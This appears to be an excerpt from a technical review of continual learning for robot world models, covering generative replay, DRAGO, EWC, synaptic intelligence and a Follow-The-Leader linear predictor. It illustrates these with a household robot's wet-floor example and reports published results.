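*ARCADE* (Yadav, Das and colleagues, 2025) adapts the predictor instead of its buffer. A neural network learns useful features of the state and action before deployment and then stays fixed. On the robot, only a linear layer on top of this network keeps learning. It uses Bayesian regression, which gives each weight a mean and a precision. The precision grows as evidence accumulates, and the higher it is, the less the weight changes in response to new data.

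At each step, the method checks whether the latest observation fits better with unchanged dynamics or with dynamics that have just changed. If they have changed, it multiplies the old precision by $\beta^2$, where $\beta$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\beta = 0.1$, for example, 100 past stops count as much as one, so the next stop moves the estimate halfway to the new value instead of about 1% of the way. Since one odd observation may be noise, the method keeps several possible histories of changes and weights their predictions by how well each history explains the data.

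Change detection reduced the prediction error from 10.28 to 5.83 in a cart-and-pole simulation with a push and changes in mass. Yadav and colleagues also flew a real quadrotor that carried a swinging load and dropped it mid-flight. With the heaviest load at the highest speed, the average tracking error was 0.269 m for a controller with a fixed model, 0.135 m for their method without change detection and 0.120 m with it. Most of the improvement in flight therefore came from other parts of the system, though change detection also helped the quadrotor recover faster after the drop.

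Weakening old evidence is gentler than deleting it because the old average values remain until new data change them. But a detected change weakens the evidence for every situation, including those the robot hasn't visited since. If the robot detects worn tyres on a dry floor, later dry steps can more easily shift the weights that dry-floor and wet-floor predictions share. The method doesn't keep a library of earlier dynamics, so it may have to relearn old ones that return after a long time. The features are also fixed, so the linear layer can't learn a distinction that they don't contain.

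### What specialising costs when a rare situation returns

All of these methods gain accuracy or return in the situations the agent currently meets. None of the experiments made a rare mistake much more serious than a common one. This matters especially for tracking, because a tracking predictor makes its largest errors just after a situation changes. The robot is also moving fastest during its first steps on wet tiles, so a predictor that takes ten steps to learn the new stopping distance may learn it only after the robot has broken plates.

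Whether the gain is worth this cost depends on how often the situation returns. Suppose specialising earns the robot an extra $g$ per day, the rare situation returns every $T$ days, and the robot then makes $n$ mistakes, each costing $c$, before it has relearned the situation. Specialising pays if

$$gT > nc .$$

Suppose the robot gets a reward of 1 per delivery and specialising lets it make four more deliveries a day. If relearning wet floors takes ten skids, each with a penalty of 5, specialising increases total reward only if mopping days are more than 12.5 days apart. With weekly mopping, it reduces total reward. If one of those skids could injure a resident, no realistic number of extra deliveries would make up for it. The calculation also assumes that the engineer knows $T$, which is hard to estimate when rare events are far apart.

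Even outdated recordings can be worth keeping when fresh ones are scarce. In the simple model that Yang, Thompson and Konidaris use, with $n_o$ old observations and $n_f$ fresh ones, the best weight for the old average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2/n_f}{M^2+\sigma^2/n_o+\sigma^2/n_f} .$$

Suppose worn tyres add 20 cm to every stop, the robot has ten old skids, and distances again vary by 20 cm.

| New skids on worn tyres | Best weight for the ten old skids |
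|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 48% |
| 10 | 8% |
| 100 | 0.9% |

On dry floors, the robot may have 10,000 new stops within weeks, so the best weight for its old dry stops is about 0.01%. After the same change in the tyres, the robot should therefore drop its old dry recordings but keep its old skids. The skids now understate the stopping distance, but until the robot skids again, they are its only evidence that it needs more room to stop on wet tiles than on dry ones.

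An engineer can also leave old recordings out of training without erasing them. If the robot moves to a carpeted house, the recordings of its skids could stay on disk while the predictor specialises in carpet. If somebody knows in advance that the robot will enter a tiled kitchen again, the predictor could train on those recordings first.

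## Rehearsing generated experience instead of stored data

Old recordings are not always available for training. Sun and colleagues point out that, besides the storage and privacy limits discussed earlier, a device may run a model whose original training data are proprietary. This is becoming common in robotics. In *World Action Models Enable Continual Imitation Learning with Recurrent Generative Replays*, Govind, Reilly and colleagues (2026) report that developers now train large robot models on private datasets that they rarely release.

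A trained network still contains some of what it learned from data that is no longer available. Pseudo-rehearsal, or generative replay, uses trained networks to produce examples that can replace that data.

### The basic method

1. Before learning from new data, the agent freezes a copy of its predictor and of a generator, a network trained to produce states and actions like those it has met.
2. The generator produces old-looking inputs.
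3. The frozen predictor labels each input with the next state it expects.
4. The new predictor trains on these labelled examples together with fresh transitions.

The two-weight predictor from earlier shows why this can work. After it had fitted the wet floor, training on dry floors reduced its wet-floor prediction from 1 to 0.64. If a generator also supplies the wet-floor input $(0.6, 0.8)$, which the frozen copy labels 1, training on both floors together leads to the weights $(0, 1.25)$, which fit both exactly.

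A poor generator can be worse than none. Suppose it understates moisture and produces $(0.8, 0.4)$ instead. The frozen copy labels this 0.8, and the only weights that fit both this example and the dry floor are $(0, 2)$. The wet-floor prediction is then 1.6, an error of 0.6, compared with 0.36 without rehearsal. The new predictor also learns the frozen copy's mistakes, because it is trained to match the copy's predictions.

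Anthony Robins described pseudo-rehearsal in 1995, in a form which used random patterns as inputs. *Continual Learning Using World Models for Pseudo-Rehearsal* (Ketz, Kolouri and Pilly, 2019) applied it to a world model that learned three Atari games in random order, returning to each game several times. After each period of training on a game, saved copies of the networks generated 1,000 sequences of play, each starting from a random point in the model's compressed representation of the screen. The predictor then trained on one generated sequence for every real one from the next game.

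Over ten repetitions, rehearsal significantly reduced the prediction error on held-out recordings of all three games. The agent didn't need to know which game it was playing. However, the network that compressed the screen had trained on all the games in advance, so only the predictor was at risk of forgetting. Rehearsal also helped the agent keep its skill in only one game. It made no significant difference in another, and in the third the agent earned almost no reward with or without rehearsal.

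### How DRAGO protects a predictor

Sun and colleagues' method, DRAGO, is closer to the household robot's problem because the dynamics stay the same from task to task. The agent keeps no earlier transitions, but it is told when the task changes.

For task $i$, the new predictor $T_i$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\,\big\|s' - T_i(s,a)\big\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\,\big\|T_{\text{old}}(\hat s,\hat a) - T_i(\hat s,\hat a)\big\|^2 .$$

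The first term is the ordinary prediction error on the current task. The second penalises disagreement with the frozen predictor $T_{\text{old}}$ on generated states and actions, and $\lambda$ weights this penalty. The generator produces actions as well as states because randomly chosen actions may not resemble those the agent would take. Since both the generator and $T_{\text{old}}$ make mistakes, the agent trains on generated data only once every 10 or 20 steps.

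The generator, a variational autoencoder (VAE), can also forget. A VAE learns to compress examples into short codes and rebuild them, and can then turn random codes into new examples. Before each new task, DRAGO freezes a copy of the generator, then trains the next generator on real steps from the new task and examples produced by the copy. The agent therefore needs only one old predictor and one old generator, however many tasks it has learned.

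DRAGO also sends the agent back to states that the old predictor handled well and the current one doesn't. Let $e_{\text{old}}$ and $e_{\text{new}}$ be the two predictors' errors on the step the agent has just taken. The exploration reward in the paper simplifies to

$$\frac{1}{1+e_{\text{old}}} - \frac{\alpha}{1+e_{\text{new}}} .$$

With Sun and colleagues' setting of $\alpha = 0.5$, it gives these values:

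| State | Old predictor's error | Current predictor's error | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 0.1 | 2.0 | 0.74 |
| Known to both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.45 |
| New to both | 2.0 | 2.0 | 0.17 |
| Learned only recently | 2.0 | 0.1 | −0.12 |

The agent gets the most reward in states it has forgotten, as intended. But it also gets a fair amount in familiar states where it has forgotten nothing, more than it gets in states that are new to both predictors.

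A separate policy, the "reviewer", pursues this reward while the main policy works on the task, and both train the same predictor. When Sun and colleagues gave the exploration reward to the main policy instead, a simulated cheetah's returns fell from 653 to 583 on running, from 587 to 404 on jumping, and from 624 to 331 on moving backwards. The reviewer avoids this conflict between exploration and the task, but it takes as many steps in the environment as the main policy. For the household robot, those steps would include deliberately driving onto wet tiles.

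### What DRAGO retained and transferred

Sun and colleagues trained an agent in each of a gridworld's four rooms in turn, then mapped its predictor's accuracy across the gridworld. With DRAGO, the predictor stayed accurate in most of the places it had learned, instead of forgetting earlier rooms almost completely. The maps measure the predictor's accuracy directly, but the paper gives no overall accuracy figure.

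Researchers tested DRAGO on a simulated two-legged walker that had learned four tasks in a row. They kept its world model, reset its policy and value estimates, and let it relearn earlier tasks for 40,000 steps. They reported returns, which measure the world model's quality only indirectly. The return on running was 371 with DRAGO and 301 with ordinary training, compared with 741 and 686 on walking, and 871 and 464 on standing.

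Other tests, such as breaking into a run from the middle of a jump, required knowledge from more than one task. The agent had 20 episodes to learn each new task. The table gives average returns for DRAGO, ordinary continued training, training with a penalty on changing important weights, and training from scratch.

| New task | DRAGO | Continued training | Weight penalty | From scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
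| Cheetah: jump, then run | 107 | 94 | 55 | 27 |
| Cheetah: jump while running | 249 | 129 | 157 | 183 |
| Cheetah: jump, then run backwards | 332 | 74 | 30 | 45 |
| Cheetah: jump while running backwards | 147 | 141 | 118 | 130 |
| Walker: walk, then run | 332 | 229 | 287 | 52 |
| Walker: run, then go backwards | 146 | 129 | 150 | 60 |
| Walker: go backwards, then run | 230 | 241 | 254 | 41 |
| Walker: stand, then run | 266 | 183 | 177 | 64 |

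DRAGO had the highest average on six of the eight tasks, but several of its leads were small compared with the variation between runs. With longer training, the agent that started from scratch did best at jumping while running backwards, so DRAGO did not fully prevent the loss of plasticity described earlier.

Removing either generated rehearsal or the reviewer from DRAGO usually made transfer worse, although the cheetah did about as well without rehearsal at jumping while running forwards. In the gridworld, the reviewer alone still preserved some accuracy in earlier rooms. DRAGO also transferred better there than a version of Ketz and colleagues' method whose generator did not keep learning.

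In another comparison, an agent stored real transitions in as much memory as DRAGO's generator used. DRAGO transferred better and preserved more of the map. This supports using a generator when storage is limited, at least when all the old data matter about equally.

### Robot models that generate their own practice

A world action model predicts both what a robot's cameras will record and what the robot should do, so it can generate whole practice runs of an old task. Govind and colleagues start each run with a real observation from the new task and the written instruction for an old one, then feed the model's predictions back into it. They tested this on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects. Ordinary training on four new tasks in turn erased 83% to 100% of the success on earlier tasks, depending on the task set. Generated practice reduced the loss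 to between 18% and 45%, while stored real demonstrations kept it to 7% or less.

They found two main faults in the generated runs. The images got worse as the runs went on, and the actions stopped matching them. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Free Continual Learning for World Action Model with Rectified Generative Replay*, deal with the mismatch and with another fault, that the model doesn't recognise when it has finished a task and keeps moving. Their method needs no stored observations:

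1. The model generates 40 practice runs of an old task from its written instruction.
2. A separate vision-language model finds the point at which each run completes the task, and the method cuts off the rest. It discards runs that never complete the task.
3. A simulator containing only the robot carries out the generated actions. The method compares the resulting motion with the robot's motion in the generated video.
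4. The 20 runs with the closest match join the training data for the next task.

The next table averages results over four sets of ten LIBERO tasks. Forgetting is the average drop in a task's success rate after later training, in percentage points.

| Practice data | Final success | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.5% | 80.2 |
| Generated runs, uncorrected | 70.4% | 16.5 |
| Generated runs, corrected | 92.7% | 2.3 |
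| Stored real demonstrations | 94.6% | 0.1 |

Both corrections were necessary. On one task set, success fell from 94.0% to 80.8% without the motion check and to 70.8% without the cut-off, lower than with no corrections at all. A real robot that learned five sandwich-making tasks completed an average of 89.5% of the steps with corrected practice, compared with 28.5% without practice and 91.8% with real demonstrations.

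Fang and colleagues also tested parts of the model separately to see which had forgotten. They showed it real observations of old tasks and had it infer the actions, an ability called inverse dynamics. With no practice data, the model kept only 8% of its original success after the next task, but with corrected practice it kept more than 75%. Video prediction retained 78% of its score even without practice, so the model could still generate convincing videos of old tasks while choosing actions that failed.

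The 78% figure may overstate how well video prediction was preserved, because the score is a logarithmic measure of pixel error. If the score started at 25 decibels, keeping 78% of it would mean that the squared pixel error had grown about 3.5 times. The score also averages over all pixels, so it can hide an error in the small part of the image that determines what happens next.

The motion check could remove the rare situations that the household robot needs to practise. Suppose the model correctly generates a video of the robot braking on wet tiles and sliding. A simulator without a wet floor would show the robot stopping, so the method would treat the video as a mistake and might discard it.

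### When an inaccurate world model is enough

*Dream to Remember* (Tharwat, Nematollahi and colleagues, 2026) uses imagined practice to keep a policy, rather than a predictor, from forgetting. The method starts with a large frozen policy that turns random noise into actions. A small steering network learns to choose the noise so that the actions succeed more often. Training this network on a new task can make it forget how to steer the policy on older ones.

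To prevent this, Tharwat and colleagues use a frozen world model to generate runs of the old tasks from stored first frames. In the generated states, a penalty keeps the steering network close to its earlier behaviour. Their rehearsal needs no reward, whereas Nijjer's dream rehearsal, described earlier, ranks its generated runs by reward.

The method was tested on eight new LIBERO tasks that the world model had not been trained on. In a check of the model's accuracy, policies trained to copy real demonstrations of these tasks succeeded 74.9% of the time, while policies trained to copy the model's imagined versions of the same demonstrations succeeded only 19.6% of the time. The world model was therefore too inaccurate for learning the new tasks, so the steering network learned them in the environment and used the model only to practise earlier ones.

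| How the steering network practised old tasks | Final success on the eight tasks | Forgetting, in points | Frames stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | 16.9% | 78.3 | None |
| At stored first frames only | 36.4% | 52.5 | About 400 |
| On stored runs | 73.9% | 11.6 | About 59,000 |
| In the world model | 74.9% | 8.3 | About 400 |

Imagined practice worked as well as stored runs, even though the world model simulated the tasks poorly. The model only supplies the states for practice, and the earlier steering network supplies the correct behaviour in each one. An error in an imagined state therefore changes which state is used for the comparison, but the earlier network still sets the target. A policy that learns by trial and error inside the model is more vulnerable because it can exploit the model's mistakes.

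This is only partly reassuring for someone who wants to protect a predictor from forgetting. DRAGO's generator also supplies only inputs, so moderately inaccurate ones might be good enough. But the old predictor supplies the training targets for those inputs, including any errors it makes. Tharwat and colleagues also avoid forgetting in the world model by never training it, which the household robot couldn't do if its predictor had to learn about new tyres.

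### How rare situations disappear from a generator

A generator learns what is typical in its training data. When Fang and colleagues allowed only one practice run per old task, a generated run worked better than a real one, with 79.2% success against 69.6%. They suggest that the generated run reflects the model's typical behaviour, whereas a single real demonstration may be unusual. With more runs per task, real demonstrations did better, because generated runs "add little new coverage". For rare situations, the robot needs the unusual demonstrations.

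Imbalance in the training data can make generated examples of rare situations worse as well as scarcer. *CORAL* (Rodriguez, Stromberg and Welfert, 2025) studied image generators trained on data in which some classes were much more common than others. Images of rare classes were less varied and of lower quality, partly because the network represented these classes much like common ones and borrowed their features. The imbalance itself contributed to the problem, in addition to the small number of examples. A generated wet tile might similarly acquire features of a dry one, such as the weak moisture reading in the earlier example.

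The problem gets worse when each generator learns from the previous one. *A Tale of Tails* (2024) describes earlier work that attributes this to limited samples, which leave out improbable cases, and to models that can't represent all the data. Limited samples alone can eliminate a rare situation. Suppose wet floors make up 0.1% of a generator's output, and each new generator learns about old situations from 1,000 generated steps. Even if every generator perfectly reproduces the frequencies in its training data, there is a 37% chance that the first 1,000 steps contain no wet floor, which leaves later generators nothing to learn it from. The chance that wet floors have disappeared rises to 73% after five rounds and 84% after ten. With 100,000 generated steps per round, they are unlikely to disappear within ten rounds.

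More samples don't prevent dilution. In DRAGO's published algorithm, each generator gives equal weight to real steps from the new task and generated steps from all earlier tasks combined. If each generator reproduces that mix, the first task's share halves with every new task, falling to one-eighth after four tasks and 1 in 512 after ten. Wet floors that made up 0.1% of the first task's data would make up about 0.0002% of the generator's output after ten tasks.

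*Marginal Replay vs Conditional Replay for Continual Learning* (Lesort, Gepperth and colleagues, 2018) measured this effect in image generators that learned ten classes one at a time. When the number of generated images stayed the same in every round, the final generator produced far too few images of the oldest classes. One remedy was to generate more images as the number of classes grew. The other was to train the generator to produce a requested class, so that the researchers could ask for equal numbers of each. If the household robot has a moisture sensor, an engineer could request wet floors in the same way, but unlabelled situations would remain a problem.

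Errors in the generated examples also build up. *Continual Learning of Diffusion Models with Generative Distillation* (2023) found that images of earlier tasks became smooth and lost detail when a generator repeatedly trained on its own output. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), VAEs, the type of generator DRAGO uses, gradually lose rare patterns when retrained this way. Sun and colleagues warn that their generator's memory could become "blurry" as tasks accumulate. They didn't see this happen, but each of their agents learned only three or four fairly simple tasks.

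None of the world-model experiments described here measured how often a generator reproduced a situation that was rare from the start, or how the predictor's error on it changed. The closest is an additional experiment by Ketz and colleagues, in which a predictor learned six Atari games in turn. They estimated how many of the imagined steps belonged to each earlier game. The shares were uneven, and prediction error tended to increase more for games with smaller shares (rank correlation −0.58, $p = 0.02$). This is a correlation across a few games, none of which was rare in the original data.

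Several methods try to keep the less common data. *Multi-Generator Continual Learning for Robust Delay Prediction in 6G* (2025) argues that a single generator tends to keep only the most common patterns in its data, so it uses several. *Continual Visual Reinforcement Learning with a Life-Long World Model* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combines generated experience with a world model that represents each task's dynamics separately. This may stop tasks from blending together, but it wouldn't separate conditions within the same task, such as wet and dry floors. *Data-Free Generative Replay for Class-Incremental Learning on Imbalanced Data* (2024) adjusts how often its generator produces each class, which requires someone to define the classes.

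Fresh real data can also help. Sun and colleagues suggest that the reviewer's steps could help the generator retain what it has learned, although in their published algorithm the generator trains only on the main policy's steps. *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026) cites earlier work in which generators avoided collapse when new data were added to the old instead of replacing them. An agent that can't keep any data can't do this, but if storage space is the only obstacle, the household robot could keep its few recordings of skids, which need little memory, and use the generator for ordinary driving.

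## Limiting how new data change the predictor

Stored recordings and generated examples reduce forgetting by giving the predictor old situations to train on. Other methods limit how each new example changes the predictor. Some make important weights harder to change, some give different situations mostly separate weights, and some replace gradient descent with a calculation that fits all past data at every step.

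### Penalties on changing important weights

Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues (2016), in *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks*, introduced the best-known penalty, elastic weight consolidation (EWC). Suppose a network has learned task A and its weights are $\theta^*$. While it learns task B, EWC minimises

$$L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2 .$$

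The penalty acts like a spring that pulls each weight back to its old value. The stiffness $F_i$ is a diagonal entry of the Fisher information matrix and measures how strongly the predictions for task A depend on that weight, while $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts. Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the penalty on handwritten digits whose pixels were scrambled differently for each task. When all weights had the same stiffness, the network remembered more of the first task but couldn't learn the second properly, whereas with EWC it learned both.

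Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017), in *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, estimate importance during training instead of afterwards. At every update, synaptic intelligence multiplies each weight's gradient by the change in that weight. Summed over a task, with the sign reversed, these products give $\omega_k$, roughly how much of the fall in the loss came from weight $k$. At the end of the task, the method adds

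$$\frac{\omega_k}{\Delta_k^2 + \xi}$$

to the weight's importance $\Omega_k$. Here $\Delta_k$ is how far the weight moved during the task, and $\xi$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The penalty on the next task is $c\sum_k \Omega_k(\theta_k-\tilde\theta_k)^2$, where $\tilde\theta$ holds the weights at the end of the last task and $c$ sets the penalty's strength.

The calculation takes little compute because it uses only each weight's own history. *Theories of synaptic memory consolidation and intelligent plasticity for continual learning* (2024) notes that under plain gradient descent, adding up a weight's squared updates gives an estimate of its contribution.

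The two-weight predictor from earlier shows what these penalties can and can't do. It first fits the wet floor, with weights of $(0.6, 0.8)$ for motion and moisture, and then trains on dry floors until its weights stop changing. The table assumes that the loss is half the squared error and that $\xi$ is negligible.

| Penalty during dry-floor training | Final weights | Dry-floor prediction (target 0) | Wet-floor prediction (target 1) |
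|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0.8) | 0 | 0.64 |
| EWC, $\lambda = 1$ | (0.16, 0.8) | 0.16 | 0.74 |
| EWC, $\lambda = 10$ | (0.47, 0.8) | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| Synaptic intelligence, $c = 1$ | (0.30, 0.8) | 0.30 | 0.82 |
| EWC with the full Fisher matrix | (0, 1.25) | 0 | 1 |

Both standard penalties reduce the forgetting, but only by making the dry-floor prediction worse. They hold the moisture weight at 0.8, but fitting both floors requires it to rise to 1.25. The full Fisher matrix allows this increase because its off-diagonal entries record that a higher moisture weight can make up for a lower motion weight. That matrix has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights, so EWC keeps only the diagonal.

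Rare situations also get the weakest protection, because $F_i$ is an average over the old data. Suppose the robot has learned both floors and 0.1% of its steps were wet. The moisture weight then has an importance of 0.00064, while the motion weight's is almost 1. Changes to a weight that matters only on wet floors are therefore penalised very little, however serious the resulting errors would be.

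### Why the penalties need task boundaries

EWC calculates the Fisher matrix when one task ends and another begins. Synaptic intelligence updates its importance totals and reference weights at the same point. The household robot's experience has no such point. If an engineer picked an arbitrary day for these calculations, the penalty would protect whatever the network had learned by then, including any errors in its predictions about wet floors.

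Kirkpatrick and colleagues faced this problem with an agent that learned ten Atari games, returning to each several times. They gave it a task-recognition module, which keeps a statistical model of the observations in each game. The module adds a new model when the existing ones fit recent data poorly. For each recognised game, the agent also had a separate short-term replay buffer and a few game-specific weights.

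On a scale where random play scores 0 and human-level play on all ten games scores 10, an agent without EWC stayed below 1. Agents with EWC learned to play several games. Telling them which game they were playing improved their scores only modestly, so the module evidently recognised games well enough. Wet and dry tiles may be harder to tell apart, because they can look almost the same, while Atari games look very different from one another.

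The agent also applied the penalty only to games it had played for at least 20 million frames. At ten steps a second, the household robot would need 23 days of nonstop driving on wet tiles to reach that threshold.

For long sequences of tasks, Kirkpatrick and colleagues suggest adding a new penalty for each task, but *Towards continual task learning in artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that they derived the formula for only two tasks and that later work questioned its use with more. *Efficient Continual Learning in Neural Networks with Embedding Regularization* (2019) describes an online version of EWC that keeps only the latest reference weights and one running Fisher matrix. This saves memory, but someone still has to decide when to update the reference weights.

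Liu and colleagues ran synaptic intelligence without task boundaries by treating every training sample as a new task. The reference weights then move along with the network's weights, so the penalty can slow gradual drift but can't pull the weights back to where they were on the last mopping day.

*Free-Energy-Gated Plasticity for Real-Time Online Motor Learning in Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) takes the opposite approach in a comparison method. The method recalculates each weight's importance after every update but keeps the reference weights at their starting values. In the household robot, this would protect what the network had learned before it left the factory, but it would also penalise the weight changes needed to learn about the owner's kitchen.

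### Sparse features and overlap

A penalty limits the effects of overlap between situations, while sparse features reduce the overlap itself. A feature is a number that the model computes from its input, and in a sparse model, most features are zero for any given input. If dry and wet floors activate different features, an update for one barely changes the prediction for the other. Researchers have pursued this idea since the early work on forgetting around 1990.

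For a linear model, the overlap between two inputs $x$ and $x'$ is the inner product of their features, $\langle\phi(x),\phi(x')\rangle$. Ideally, the overlap is zero for dissimilar inputs and large for similar ones, so that the robot can apply what it learns on one dry tile to the next. Complete separation would prevent forgetting but also useful transfer, so the robot would have to learn again on wet floors that a heavy tray lengthens its stopping distance.

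Sparsity alone rarely removes all overlap between the features that different inputs activate. If two inputs each activated a random 40 out of 1,000 features, they would share at least one about 81% of the time. With 9,000 features, the chance would still be about 16%.

Liu and colleagues tested this on the drifting stream described earlier, in which the function stays fixed but the inputs shift. They trained a linear model by gradient descent on increasingly sparse features. Greater sparsity lowered the error, but the model still forgot badly until it had 9,000 features, of which at most 40 were active at once. A model with the same features that was refitted to all past data at every step didn't forget, even when the features overlapped more.

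### The Follow-The-Leader predictor

That second model follows a rule called Follow-The-Leader, which at every step uses the weights that best fit all the data so far. A neural network can only approximate this by retraining on its whole history, which takes longer as the history grows. Liu and colleagues use a linear model because it can summarise the history in two matrices of fixed size.

The model first turns the state and action into sparse features:

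1. **Random projection.** It multiplies the input by a fixed matrix of random numbers. Inputs that were close together mostly stay close together.
2. **Soft binning.** It places each projected value on a grid and splits a weight of 1 between the two nearest grid points. On a grid with points at 0, 1, 2 and 3, for example, the value 1.7 becomes $(0, 0.3, 0.7, 0)$. (The paper's worked example swaps the 0.3 and 0.7, but its code uses this order.)
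3. **Stacking.** It repeats this on many grids with different random projections and joins the results into one long list, $\phi(x)$.

Ordinary binning would record only that 1.7 lies between 1 and 2, so it couldn't distinguish 1.7 from 1.2. The robot-control experiments used 300 two-dimensional grids, each with 100 features, of which at most four were active for any input. In total, there were 30,000 features, with at most 1,200 active at once.

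The prediction is $\phi(x)^\top W$, where $W$ holds the weights. After each step, the model adds the new input's features and the observed change in state, $y$, to two running sums:

$$A \leftarrow A + \phi(x)\phi(x)^\top, \qquad B \leftarrow B + \phi(x)\,y^\top .$$

The matrix $A$ records how often features occurred together, and $B$ records what happened when they did. If $A$ is invertible, the weights with the lowest total squared error over the whole history are

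$$W = A^{-1}B .$$

The model needs no recordings, and the order of the data doesn't affect the answer. But the matrices take up memory. With 30,000 features, $A$ has 900 million entries and takes up 3.6 GB at four bytes per entry, however long the robot runs.

Solving for all 30,000 weights at every step would be too slow, so the method solves only for the weights of the active features, $s$, and leaves the others, $\bar s$, as they are:

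$$W_s = A_{ss}^{-1}\big(B_s - A_{s\bar s}W_{\bar s}\big).$$

The subtracted term accounts for what the unchanged weights already explain. The amount of arithmetic grows roughly with the cube of the number of weights, so solving for 1,200 weights instead of 30,000 takes about 1/15,000 as much.

### The update on two floors

The two-weight predictor can use the same update if motion and moisture serve directly as its features. Suppose it has seen $n$ dry samples, $(1, 0)$ with target 0, and one wet sample, $(0.6, 0.8)$ with target 1. The sums are

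$$A = \begin{pmatrix} n+0.36 & 0.48\\ 0.48 & 0.64\end{pmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{pmatrix}0.6\\0.8\end{pmatrix}.$$

The solution is $W = (0, 1.25)$ for every $n \geq 1$, so a million more dry samples leave the wet-floor prediction at exactly 1. Gradient descent on the same dry samples reduced that prediction to 0.64. EWC also kept a summary of the wet floor, but it discarded the off-diagonal 0.48, the entry that links the two weights.

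The faster update, which changes only active weights, doesn't always reach this solution straight away. A dry sample activates only the motion feature, so it can't change the moisture weight. The next table assumes a tiny penalty on large weights, which makes the equations solvable when the predictor has seen only one kind of floor.

| Data so far | Weights, full solution | Weights, active update | Wet-floor prediction, active update |
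|---|---|---|---|
| One dry, then one wet | (0, 1.25) | (0, 1.25) | 1 |
| The same, then 1,000 dry | (0, 1.25) | (0, 1.25) | 1 |
| One wet, then one dry | (0, 1.25) | (0.16, 0.8) | 0.74 |
| One wet, then 1,000 dry | (0, 1.25) | (0.0002, 0.8) | 0.64 |
| The same, then one more wet | (0, 1.25) | (0, 1.25) | 1 |

If the wet sample comes first, the active update forgets as much as gradient descent does. The information is still in $A$ and $B$, and one more wet sample restores the right weights, but the robot makes the bad prediction before that sample arrives. An engineer could avoid this by occasionally solving for all the weights, for example while the robot charges. A robot will usually have driven on dry floors before it meets a wet one, so this exact sequence is unlikely. But with thousands of features, a wet floor may activate some new features and some familiar ones, and it's unclear how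 often a similar problem occurs.

### Results on control tasks

Liu and colleagues tested the predictor in agents that also learn from imagined steps. They kept the rest of each agent the same and compared their model with neural networks trained in four ways:

- **Full replay** trained on all past data until the error stopped improving.
- **Reservoir replay** trained on a random sample of the history, with 100 transitions for the simpler tasks and 5,000 for robot control.
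- **Synaptic intelligence** used the version that treats every sample as a task.
- **Online training** used only the latest 256 transitions.

In the Gridworld described earlier, where the data narrowed over time, every network except the one with full replay failed, and the agents earned almost no reward. The Follow-The-Leader model learned accurately and helped its agent learn faster than one without a world model. It also outperformed every alternative on two other simple tasks, Mountain Car and Acrobot.

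On three simulated robots, synaptic intelligence and reservoir replay reduced forgetting somewhat, but both did worse than full replay on every robot. The Follow-The-Leader model matched or beat full replay. Online training was worse than having no world model.

The comparison with full replay is the most informative, because full replay and the Follow-The-Leader model both had access to the whole history. The reservoir of 100 transitions was very small. A larger one improved the agent's performance in the Gridworld but required more computation, and the Follow-The-Leader model still reached the best performance there in the least time. However, the results are learning curves of the agents' returns, which don't show how well each model predicted situations that were rare throughout training.

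### The Online Agent and Continual Bench

*Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*, published at ICML in 2025, builds the Online Agent around this predictor. Its five authors include all four from the 2024 paper. The agent has no learned policy or value estimate, so it can't have the fault seen in Nijjer's experiments, where the policy forgot a puzzle that the predictor had retained. Instead, it plans afresh at every step by the repeated sampling described earlier, with 150 action sequences of 15 steps in each of three rounds.

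The agent receives the reward function for each task, so it only has to learn the world's dynamics. If these are the same in every task, what it learns is useful for all of them. An earlier benchmark, Continual World, doesn't meet this condition. It uses the same part of the state for the position of a door handle in one task and a drawer handle in another. When pulled, a door handle moves in an arc and a drawer handle moves in a straight line, so the correct predictions for similar inputs can conflict.

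Continual Bench avoids the conflict by placing six tasks around one simulated robot arm. The arm must pick up and place a block, press a button, open a door, unplug a peg, close a window and turn off a tap, in that order. The state has 26 numbers, including the positions of all the objects. Consecutive tasks are as far apart as possible, so the data change sharply at each switch while the physics stays the same.

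The next table compares agents that plan in the same way but learn their world models differently. Final success is the average success across all six tasks after the agent has practised the last one. Failure while learning is the average failure rate on the task the agent was practising at the time. Each method was run seven times.

| World model | Final success | Failure while learning |
|---|---|---|
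| Network, current task only | 24.9% | 37.7% |
| Network, synaptic intelligence | 40.0% | 33.6% |
| Network, reservoir of 10,000 transitions | 61.8% | 30.8% |
| Network, all past data | 73.1% | 31.0% |
| Online Agent | 72.9% | 27.6% |

The Online Agent matched the final performance of the network that kept everything, and it failed slightly less while learning. It did much better than synaptic intelligence, even though the researchers signalled the end of each task to that method in this test. The world model's errors on old tasks, mentioned earlier, stayed nearly constant, which supports the same conclusion.

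The paper also reports results for EWC, but only in an agent without a world model. That agent finished with 31.5% success, compared with 0.7% for the same agent trained only on the current task. This difference suggests that EWC protected some skills, but it doesn't show how well EWC would protect a predictor.

Continual Bench suits the Online Agent well because the state contains everything needed to distinguish the tasks, the dynamics never change, and the agent practises each task for a long time. A wet floor that appears in one step out of 100,000 would be a harder test.

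### What a regret bound guarantees

*Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* describes its world model as "immune to forgetting by construction" and supports this with a bound on regret. If $\ell_t(W)$ is the squared error at step $t$ and $W_t$ are the weights the agent used then, the regret after $T$ steps is

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(W_t) - \min_W \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ell_t(W).$$

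This is the extra error the agent made compared with the best fixed weights, chosen with hindsight. (The paper also uses "regret" for the failure rate in the table above, which is a different quantity.) For a model with $D$ features, of which $K$ are active at a time, the abstract gives a bound of order

$$\sqrt{K^2 D\log T}.$$

Because this grows more slowly than $T$, the average extra error per step eventually approaches zero, which is a guarantee about typical steps. Suppose the robot skids ten times in a million steps, and its squared error exceeds that of the best fixed weights by 1 on each skid and equals it on every other step. Its regret is 10, or 0.00001 per step. The predictor could fail on every skid and still satisfy a bound as small as $\log T$, which is about 14 after a million steps.

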